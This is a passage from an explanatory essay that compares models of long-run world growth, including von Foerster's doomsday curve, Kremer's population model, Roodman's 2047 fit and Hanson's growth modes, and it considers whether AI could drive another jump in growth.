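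The measure covers only US patents, so it misses inventions that people never patented or patented only elsewhere. Similar wording shows that an idea influenced later patents, not that it changed how people live. Kelly and colleagues used text from the patent office's website for patents from 1976 onwards and from Google's patent search for older ones, so differences in text quality could affect comparisons between the two periods.

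### Ten thousand years of weapons

The Tasmanian and Pacific island studies left open whether larger populations invent faster, and patents don't go back far enough to test this. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, tested it on military technology, for which the evidence has survived comparatively well. They used Seshat, a database of past societies, to trace weapons and other military technologies over almost 10,000 years, up to the Industrial Revolution. The data cover ten major world regions, according to a press release from the journal's publisher (PLOS, *Rise of the War Machines*, 2021).

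World population, connections between regions and earlier major technological advances all strongly predicted changes in military technology, while a state's own population, territory and sophistication made little difference. This fits the idea that inventions spread through a large network, so a small, well-connected state can keep up with a big one. It also gives some support to step 1, since earlier advances predicted later ones.

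Checking many societies for the same kinds of technology is less biased than asking experts to name great events, but some bias remains because older weapons are more likely to have vanished without trace. Causes are also hard to separate because population, trade and technology all grew over the same millennia. War may be a special case too, since states that ignore their neighbours' new weapons risk destruction, whereas ignoring a better plough may only keep them poor.

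### Why a count would detect a new break late

If a sharp acceleration began in the last few years, none of these counts could confirm it yet. The military data stop too early, and the patent method can't properly score an invention until later patents exist to compare it with. AI could also distort the counts by making patent applications cheaper to write, which could increase the number of patents without a matching rise in useful inventions. If AI systems favour the same phrases, they could also make unrelated patents look alike. Quantities that people measure every year, such as economic output, are a better place to look for an earlier sign of acceleration.

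## Population and output fitted with one accelerating curve

Population and gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) don't depend on anyone's taste, unlike a list of milestones. Several researchers have fitted a single accelerating curve to thousands of years of population or output data, and the best-known curves reach infinity in the first half of this century.

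### The growth equation

Most of these curves come from one equation. If *y* is the size of the population or the economy, then

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*<sup>*B*</sup>

The number *s* sets the overall pace, and *B* sets how strongly size affects the growth rate. When *B* is 0, *y*<sup>*B*</sup> equals 1 at every size, so the growth rate is *s* and growth is exponential. When *B* is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. When *B* is 0.5, doubling the size multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before.

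Any *B* above 0 leads to infinity at a definite date. The equation implies, by a step of calculus, that *y*<sup>−*B*</sup> falls by the same amount, *sB*, every year. If *y* starts at *y*<sub>0</sub>, then *y*<sup>−*B*</sup> reaches zero after

1 / (*B* × *s* × *y*<sub>0</sub><sup>*B*</sup>) years

But *y*<sup>−*B*</sup> is 1 divided by *y*<sup>*B*</sup>, so it can be zero only if *y* is infinite. Since *s* × *y*<sub>0</sub><sup>*B*</sup> is the growth rate at the start, the time left is always 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate.

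Suppose an economy of size 1 is growing at 1% a year and *B* is 0.5. On the accelerating curve, its size becomes infinite after 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years. The table compares this economy with one that keeps growing at 1% a year.

| Year | Size with *B* = 0 | Size with *B* = 0.5 | Growth rate with *B* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 4 | 2% |
| 150 | 4.5 | 16 | 4% |
| 190 | 6.7 | 400 | 20% |
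| 199 | 7.3 | 40,000 | 200% |
| 200 | 7.4 | Infinity | Infinity |

A smaller *B* only puts off the date. With *B* at 0.01, the same economy would take 10,000 years to reach infinity.

### Doomsday on a Friday

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that while animals mostly compete with one another, people can communicate and form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better equipped, so they let the growth rate in their model rise with population size.

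"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The exponent *B* came out very close to 1, and the typical error was about 7%. With *B* near 1, world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until it becomes infinite, which the fit put at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years.

The decimal falls in mid-November, and the three chose Friday the 13th. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the date was also von Foerster's birthday and calls the exact date a joke. The doomsday paper contains several other jokes, including the calculation that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human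 about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The forecast did well for three decades. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 paper on the subject "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In the table, the actual figures up to 1990 are from Kremer's compilation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last two are United Nations estimates.

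| Year | Doomsday formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The population and formula columns cross in about 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. In the talk *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Willms shows population still ahead of the formula that year, but the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. When the predicted day arrived last month, the world had a little over eight billion people.

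Population growth fell below the rate on the curve about twenty years before total population fell below the curve. On the curve, population grows by about 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2.1% in 1980, and faster every year after that. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and fell below the curve's rate in about 1975. Comparing totals would not have shown this, because population had moved ahead of the curve in the 1960s and the curve took two decades to catch up. A good fit between a curve and a running total is therefore weak evidence that the process behind the curve is still operating.

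How seriously von Foerster meant this is debatable. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026) discussed the paper with von Foerster and recalls, in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, that he wanted to show that projecting a fixed pattern onto a system that can regulate itself is hopeless, and to get people to act before the planet's limits forced a change.

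### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in an electrical engineering department, offered little economics to explain why growth should rise with population. Kremer supplied an economic model with two parts. First, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can benefit from each invention, because it costs the same to make however many people use it. Second, as the economist Thomas Malthus argued, better technology gives people more food, more of their children survive, and the population grows until everyone is back at bare subsistence.

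Suppose a new plough raises every farmer's harvest by 1%. The extra food supports more people, but they share the same land, so each additional worker adds less than the last. If land accounts for a third of output, the population can grow by about 3% before income per head falls back to its original level. Population growth is then three times the growth rate of technology. Since the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, population grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is the growth equation with *B* equal to 1.

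The model doesn't imply that populous countries will be rich, because ideas spread across borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but used technologies invented by at least as many people.

To test the model he assembled 37 growth rates, starting with an estimated 125,000 people a million years ago. They rise enormously:

| Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
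|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BCE to 10,000 BCE | Under 0.00073% | Over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.037% | About 1,900 years |
| 1 CE to 1600 | 0.073% | About 950 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0% | About 34 years |

The population growth rate also rises roughly in step with population. Between 1500 and 1900, population grew 3.8-fold and its growth rate rose 3.3-fold. Kremer's estimates of *B* ranged from about 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he stopped at 1960 or 1980. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people and the Mongol conquests cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million, but the upward trend resumed after each.

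To separate cause from coincidence, Kremer looked for a case where population differed from place to place and ideas couldn't travel. He found one at the end of the last ice age, when rising seas completely or almost completely isolated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If each started with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest region had the most potential inventors and should have had the most advanced technology when Columbus sailed.

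| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | 0 |

Technology follows the same order. The Old World had ocean-going ships, the Americas had cities and calendars, Australia had boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania had a very simple toolkit, which Henrich later tried to explain. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the four surviving regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

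That is suggestive, but four or five regions are too few to rule out other explanations. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate as well as more inventors. The Old World had wheat, rice, cattle and horses, which could have put it ahead even if every region had held the same number of people. The model also fits the sizes of the gaps poorly. When Kremer set it to give the right population density for the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the actual figure. Still, the regional comparison is better evidence than the small studies of Pacific islands and hunter-gatherers, and it agrees with the finding by Turchin and colleagues that world population helped to predict advances in weapons.

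Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated regardless of population, with existing tools leading to new ones. To reproduce the population record, a doubling of technology would have had to raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate came nowhere near rising that much. Tools may well help people make better tools, but on this evidence the long acceleration also needed a growing population.

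### How prosperity broke the loop

More people produced more ideas, more ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This cycle broke down at the last step. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology was improving faster than that, income per person began to rise. Richer people then chose to have fewer children. Kremer lists several likely reasons: higher wages increase the income parents give up to spend time on children, women's time in particular becomes more valuable, and education becomes more important. Women worldwide had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

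Cohen complains that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This seems a little unfair, since the 1960 paper proposed cutting the birth rate by about half, and IBTimes UK reports that the rate is now slightly less than half what it was. But the paper did not predict how much of the fall would come from families' own decisions.

Kremer's model can accommodate the change. He let population growth rise with income among the poor and fall with income among the rich, and showed that under those rules population growth rises for a long time and then declines. Prosperity causes the decline, without famine or environmental collapse. But with this addition, his theory no longer implied an explosion. The growth rate of technology could keep rising or level off, depending on how strongly existing technology helps research.

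Ideas still raise output, but extra output no longer leads to more people who could have new ideas. A rich country can put a larger share of its population into research, but only up to a limit. It spends the rest of its extra output on schooling, comfort and machines. Until recently no machine could do a researcher's job, but some economists now see AI as a possible substitute for the people that economic growth no longer adds.

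### Output and the year 2047

Population stopped following the curve, but output might not have. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to find out. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) sets out the mathematics, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) explains it for general readers. Roodman preferred output to population because he considers output a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate.

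His main series for economic output starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, measured in 1990 dollars. When he plotted output against the years remaining before 2047, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear on that chart only as small deviations from the line.

The graph looks neat partly because its horizontal axis measures time backwards from 2047, which spreads out the most recent points. If the axis counted back from 2100 instead, the ancient points would hardly move, but the years from 1990 to 2019 would take up less than half as much space. The same axis made Kurzweil's milestones look so regular. Roodman's case doesn't depend on the graph, though, because he also fitted a statistical model.

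Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated the distance between curve and data as error. Roodman borrowed a technique from finance that models a share price as a trend disturbed at every moment by random shocks. A plague or an invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its growth rate, so the effect carries forward. After fitting the model to the historical data, he used it to simulate history from 10,000 BCE. In one of twenty sample runs the economy exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. The real series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs.

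Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. When the model starts from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability of never exploding is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, though Roodman had hoped the random shocks would make an explosion merely possible. This probability assumes that the equation is right. His uncertainty range covers the shocks and the estimates of *B* and *s*, but not the chance that the equation is wrong.

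The model is probably wrong in some respects, and Roodman found much of the evidence himself. For each of 14 dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked the percentile at which the next figure fell in the range of forecasts. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and any particular three would all be above the 90th percentile only one time in a thousand. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four results since 1990 were low. The economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier data, and more slowly in recent decades.

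The smooth version of the curve overpredicts recent growth. With *B* at 0.55 and 28 years left before the explosion, it has the world economy growing at 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019. The economy had doubled since 2000, growing about 3.7% a year. An economy growing at 3.7% on such a curve would have about fifty years to go, which would move the explosion from the 2040s to the late 2060s. The model gives the earlier date because it uses the size of the economy rather than its actual growth rate.

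### Why standard economics doesn't explode

Economists usually expect steady growth, and Roodman explains why the accelerating curve differs. In Robert Solow's well-known model, people reinvest some of their output in capital, such as factories, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates that nothing else in the model affects. Growth in the model is steady because Solow assumed those fixed rates. If output can also expand labour and technology, growth almost never settles at a steady rate.

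Roodman gives an example in which output and four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology) all start at 1. In every generation, each input grows by an amount equal to output. Doubling labour, capital and skills together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. So the inputs go from 1 to 2 to 6 to 42, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764. If technology stayed at 1, output would go from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

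Inventions also get harder to find, and the technical paper has a test for explosive growth that allows for this. The test adds up the shares of output that come from inputs which grow when people reinvest output, then adds 1 / (1 − φ) for technology, where φ is negative if each advance makes the next one harder to find. If the total is above 1, growth explodes. Roodman's illustrative shares are 0.3 each for labour, capital and skills, with natural resources fixed. He puts φ at about −3 from American data, so technology adds about 0.25 and the total is about 1.15.

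| | Population grows with output | Population doesn't respond to output |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.3 | – |
| Capital and skills | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Technology | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Result | Explosion | Steady growth |

The shares are rough, and a milder value of φ would push the right-hand column above 1 too. But on these figures, whether growth explodes depends on the link that broke in the twentieth century. The long record comes from a world like the left-hand column, and today's world looks more like the right-hand one. This is the main reason I doubt 2047 as a forecast for an economy in which people still do the research.

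Growth at the economic frontier has also long been steady, with American output per head rising by about 1.7% a year since 1820.

Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a prediction either. Inventions take time to spread, and that delay alone would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up to the model, simulated output rose sharply and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest, that it could spike or plunge, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

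### Was there a takeoff at all?

In a series of papers from the 2010s, the physicist Ron Nielsen argued that population and output grew hyperbolically for many centuries. In his view, the usual story of long stagnation followed by a takeoff in the Industrial Revolution is an illusion, because people mistake the flat part and the steep end of a single hyperbola for two separate periods.

He plots 1 divided by the size of the population or economy. A hyperbola with *B* equal to 1 then appears as a straight line sloping down to zero, and a takeoff would appear as a sudden downward bend. The same check works on Kremer's population figures. If they followed a single hyperbola, every number in the last column would be the same.

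| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Fall per century in 1 / population (in billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.21 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.28 |
| 1500 to 1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.36 |
| 1700 to 1800 | 610 to 900 | 0.53 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.50 |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 0.47 |

The table supports Nielsen's point about the Industrial Revolution, since it shows no change in trend after 1800. Population closely followed a hyperbola from 1700 to 1960, but it didn't follow the same one before that. The table's figures more than double between the first millennium and the eighteenth century, so growth sped up by more than a single hyperbola allows, mostly before steam engines were common.

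A takeoff that began in one country is also hard to see in world totals. Great Britain had little more than 1% of the world's people in 1800, so its growth could change completely without noticeably changing the global curve. Roodman's high results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 do point to a break in output, where the effects of industry should be clearest.

### Guesses about population, times a guess about income

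All these fits rely on figures for periods without censuses. Chinese and Roman censuses help for roughly the last two thousand years. Before about 200 BCE, Kremer's figures rest on archaeology and anthropology, and only four estimates cover the time from a million years ago to 10,000 BCE. The three oldest come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) points out that the article cited no other sources and was not peer reviewed. Most of the later numbers come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who acknowledged that they had occasionally guessed.

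Output is even less certain. Roodman's $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to that level until 1800, so for most of its length the output series is the population series in different units and isn't independent evidence that population accelerated. The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), whose million-year series Hanson and others have used, instead estimated past income per head from population growth, using the relationship between the two in modern data. This method automatically assigns lower incomes to periods of slower population growth, which builds some of the acceleration into the data.

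Different scholars' early figures often agree, but DeLong warns, in a text on Equitable Growth's website, that this doesn't make them correct. The figures also sometimes disagree. For the year 1, Kremer's table gives 170 million people, the doomsday formula gives about 95 million, and some estimates run to 300 million. On the kind of plot Nielsen uses, the gap between 170 million and 300 million is larger than the entire change since 1500.

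Kremer has a reasonable reply to part of this. If a scholar underestimates an early population, its later growth will look too fast. Random errors of this kind make small populations appear to grow quickly, so they should hide the pattern he found, in which larger populations grow faster. The pattern also remained when he repeated the test using only data from after 200 BCE, and again with three other sets of estimates. No plausible correction could bring ancient growth near 2% a year, because a population of 4 million growing at that rate would pass 8 billion in under four centuries.

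The evidence still supports a broad acceleration, but its shape is much less certain. Long intervals between data points also hide reversals here, so a population that doubled in a century and then crashed would not show up in Kremer's early figures. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has criticised the single-curve interpretation partly because the early data are so poor, and Hanson used much the same numbers to argue that history consists of a few long growth modes with abrupt jumps between them.

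## The rival reading: long steady periods broken by a few jumps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), describes the long record of output as a few growth modes rather than a single curve. Each mode is a long period of roughly steady growth, much faster than the one before. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision, which covers two million years.

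| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Increase in output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | – | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years | 246 times | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 2020 CE | 6.3 years | 144 times | Over 590-fold by 2000 |

Simply adding up three exponential curves gave a poor fit, because the economy moved from farming to industry too gradually. Hanson therefore combined the old part of the economy, *x*, and the new part, *y*, with the formula

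(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. The higher *a* is, the later the new part affects total growth. If the new part is a tenth the size of the old, its growth rate gets a weight of 9% in the total when *a* is 1, 0.4% when *a* is 2.4, and 45% when *a* is 0.094. In Hanson's best fit, *a* is 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour and so took over abruptly. It is 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming and made farms more productive.

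This gradual blending explains the odd date of 2020, when the new part was due to equal the old. Growth would still have been rising then towards the full industrial rate of nearly 12% a year. The formula implies growth of about 5.1% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2020, but the economy grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The recent slowdown therefore counts against Hanson's preferred model as well as against the accelerating curve.

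Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for this model and 10% for the best single hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers (three sizes, three growth rates and two values of *a*), while a hyperbola has only two or three, so his model should fit better.

### A next mode that doubles in two weeks

Hanson estimated how fast a new mode might grow by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble a past one. The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If growth sped up 144-fold, as it did with industry, the new doubling time would be 2.3 weeks. If it sped up 246-fold, as it did with farming, the doubling time would be 1.3 weeks. In one scenario, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

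The two answers are misleadingly close. A plain sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fits the data almost as well. Its past speed-ups imply a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Much of the difference comes from whether the years from about 1730 to 1900 count as a separate mode or as a slow transition.

The date of the next jump is even less certain. If industry had brought only as much growth as foraging or farming did, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the growth gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it put the midpoint of the move to industry in 2060, forty years later than it did with the full data.

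The foraging figure depends heavily on just two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE: about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Hanson writes in the abstract of the final version that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new growth mode with a doubling time of days.

### Whether growth sped up before industry

The two readings differ most clearly over the millennia between the first farms and the first factories. The accelerating curve implies that the growth rate rose throughout this period. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that it did. The rate certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains that at least as well as a long-running trend does.

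He fitted the growth equation to population figures from 10,000 BCE, adding later figures one at a time. The exponent *B*, which measures how strongly growth rises with size, wasn't reliably above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, *B* was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of a single figure for 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

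Garfinkel doesn't trust these figures much either. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book. Switching to Angus Maddison's estimates, another standard source, doesn't help much. For the years before 1500, they draw heavily on the same atlas that Kremer used, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

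The population estimate for the year 1 matters most. The table uses Kremer's figures of 4 million for 10,000 BCE and 425 million for 1500 throughout, and compares his figure for the year 1 with a higher one.

| Population in year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

Growth sped up if the lower figure is right, but fell by almost half if the higher one is. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended the accelerating curve in the discussion below Garfinkel's paper, agreed that errors this large are plausible. But he pointed out that discarding the figures removes some of the best evidence against the curve, because they show slower growth in those centuries than the curve predicts. He thinks continuous acceleration fits the better data from after 1500 well, and that three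 exponentials fit them terribly. Garfinkel replied that a messy changeover lasting a few centuries could look much like continuous acceleration.

Garfinkel also doubts the usual interpretation of Kremer's regressions. Suppose a population averages 50 million people while growing at 0.05% a year for thousands of years, then, after a single jump, averages 2 billion while growing at 1% a year. Its average size has risen 40-fold and its growth rate 20-fold, so the fitted equation gives a *B* of about 0.8, even if population size had nothing to do with the jump.

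Roodman, whose own model puts *B* at 0.55, had two replies. One was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, but any *B* above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out 1 but includes both steady and explosive growth.

Roodman's other reply was that few authors in this debate say how large or how random the errors in their models should be. Without those limits, any curve fits, because the author can call every gap between curve and data an error. If someone fits an S-curve that levels off in 1950 while the real population keeps rising, every later error will be in the same direction, which is a sign that the curve is wrong. Kremer checked his errors for such patterns, so Roodman thought Garfinkel's criticism went too far. Neither Hanson nor Garfinkel made such checks.

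Wages provide better evidence, at least for England. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity there (output after allowing for the labour, land and capital used) from 1250 to 1870. When fewer people farm the same land, each tends to earn more, so wages rose as plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and fell as the population recovered. By 1630, both wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had improved in the meantime, wages should have been higher for the same number of people.

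Afterwards, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. This looks more like a few breaks than a smooth rise, although the first break came long before steam power mattered. But the margin of error on these estimates is wide enough that they can't rule out the very slow growth implied by Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500.

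### Radiocarbon dates and the first farmers

Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of radiocarbon dates from each period is a rough guide to population. Garfinkel found that regional graphs of these dates often show a large, concentrated burst of growth, followed by stagnation or decline. Researchers often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming.

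In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024), Lima, Gayo and colleagues looked for such bursts in eight regions. They dated the main shift to about 10,440 years ago in the Middle East, 6,390 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia and 2,300 in Australia, where people still lived by foraging. Their method could detect only one break per region. They also report that growth sped up as population rose during these expansions, so the feedback in Kremer's model may have operated within the jumps.

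Over longer periods, the jumps are harder to see. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farmers in Europe and foragers in Wyoming and Colorado both grew by about 0.04% a year, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports that farming in Europe brought major population growth followed by collapses. Both findings could be right if the booms and collapses roughly cancelled out over thousands of years.

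A shared rate of 0.04% fits neither reading well. In Hanson's model, growth jumps with farming, and on the accelerating curve, it keeps rising with population. But population can't always have grown at this rate, because counting back from a billion people in 1800 would then give only a few individuals 50,000 years ago. Growth must have been slower at some point, so it may have sped up before farming. Zahid and colleagues suggest that the global climate, or something in human biology, set the shared rate.

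Christiano distrusts radiocarbon counts for the periods that matter here, because when people change how they live, the remains they leave in the ground change too. He also argued that accelerating growth with random disturbances would produce bursts, so a break picked out afterwards isn't strong evidence of a new mode. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the readings.

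### The case that industry was a one-off

Garfinkel leans towards a one-off change, though without much confidence. Before industry, most useful energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, so the supply of fertile land limited what an economy could produce. Fossil fuels greatly loosened that limit. Growth in farming societies also came more from new crops and newly cleared land than from organised research. An economy can escape its dependence on plants only once, so this explanation gives little reason to expect another speed-up.

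Garfinkel also pointed out that the Industrial Revolution began in one small part of the world. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain but made little technological progress at the time, which is surprising if more people reliably produce more ideas. Christiano replied that China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, and that it would probably have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe, which is a short delay on the timescale of these models. Garfinkel attributed much of that population growth to American crops such as maize and potatoes, which could grow on poor land. He cited estimates that Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840.

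Christiano objected more generally that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies, such as energy, education, law and transport, doesn't explain a sudden change unless they all changed together. Otherwise, growth should have risen gradually. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries, probably because some changes set off others, but he admits that historians' accounts of how this happened are never quite satisfying.

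AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) offers no considered view, but reports that a crude graph of output against doubling time puts the industrial revolution "almost perfectly on trend". Hanson's model would produce a similar graph. In his figures, output grew about 480-fold before growth became 246 times faster, and then 190-fold before growth became 144 times faster. Steps this regular lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a *B* of about 0.9. We therefore can't tell from the graph whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps.

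### How a small, fast-growing sector looks like a jump

Christiano suggested that apparent jumps may come from a gradual process, in which a small part of the economy grows quickly for years without much effect on the total, and then dominates it. In the table, a new sector starts at about 0.1% of the economy and doubles every two years, while everything else grows by 3% a year.

| Year | New sector's share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
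|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 10% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 36% | 17% |
| 25 | 73% | 31% |
| 30 | 93% | 39% |

Total growth barely changes for ten years and then rises eightfold in the next fifteen, even though each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. In data with one figure per century, this would look like a sudden break. The economic historian Anton Howes similarly argued in the same discussion that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming.

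Hanson looked for such a sector in the period before the last jump. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. He considered this only weak evidence that science was the new sector. Most fast-growing activities never take over the economy. They usually slow down once they depend on the rest of it for materials, workers or customers. Christiano expects the same dependence to soften any jump from AI.

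If the next jump happens this way, it should be visible in figures for the new sector years before it appears in world output. In the table, the economy grows by only 3.9% in year 10, but the new sector has already doubled five times by then.

### What each reading implies for this century

The accelerating curve is the bolder forecast, and growth has already fallen behind it. Population fell below von Foerster's curve in the 1990s, and output is growing more slowly than Roodman's curve implies. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that extrapolating growth from 1300 to 1950 gives infinite output in the later part of the twentieth century. Growth could still speed up again.

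Hanson's theory is hard to refute because it treats decades of steady growth between jumps as normal. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicted that within a century or so the economy would shift, in five years or less, to doubling every month or faster. A reader complained that most people would be dead before they could check the prediction.

The estimated chance of a third jump depends on whether we count by years or by doublings of output. Two jumps in two million years works out at a 0.01% chance per century. But in Hanson's figures, they occurred within about 26 doublings. The economy now takes about 19 years to double, so a century contains about five doublings, and the chance of a jump is roughly one in three. Counting in doublings makes more sense if new modes of growth come from people trying things, since far more people are trying things now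 than in the Stone Age. Christiano favours this approach, though he would lower the chance somewhat because growth hasn't accelerated for decades. We have only two past jumps to go on, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

Roodman pointed out that growth by jumps could still lead to a singularity. Suppose each mode is 150 times faster than the last and lasts for nine doublings. If the next mode doubles output every 2.2 weeks, it lasts about 20 weeks. The one after it doubles output every two and a half hours and lasts less than a day, and the one after that lasts about nine minutes. Because these times add up to a finite total, output would become infinite within months of the next jump. Hanson expects physical limits to stop growth first.

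Some arguments about AI depend little on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Holden Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he says he thinks his conclusions would still look about right, with somewhat weaker support, if the smooth acceleration turned out to be an illusion. He expects explosive growth mainly because of what economic models imply if machines can do research. He uses history mostly to answer people who say that growth has always been constant, and a few large jumps would be nearly as good evidence against that claim as a smooth curve.

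## How fast single technologies improve and how fast they spread

World growth figures average fast-improving products, such as microchips, with services that change little, such as haircuts. If the next jump in growth starts in a small, fast-growing sector, as Christiano suggested, it should be easier to see in figures for single technologies. Researchers have measured the improvement of some technologies precisely, and of a few over centuries. But an invention has little effect until people use it, so its spread into ordinary use, called diffusion, matters as much as its improvement.

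### The price of light

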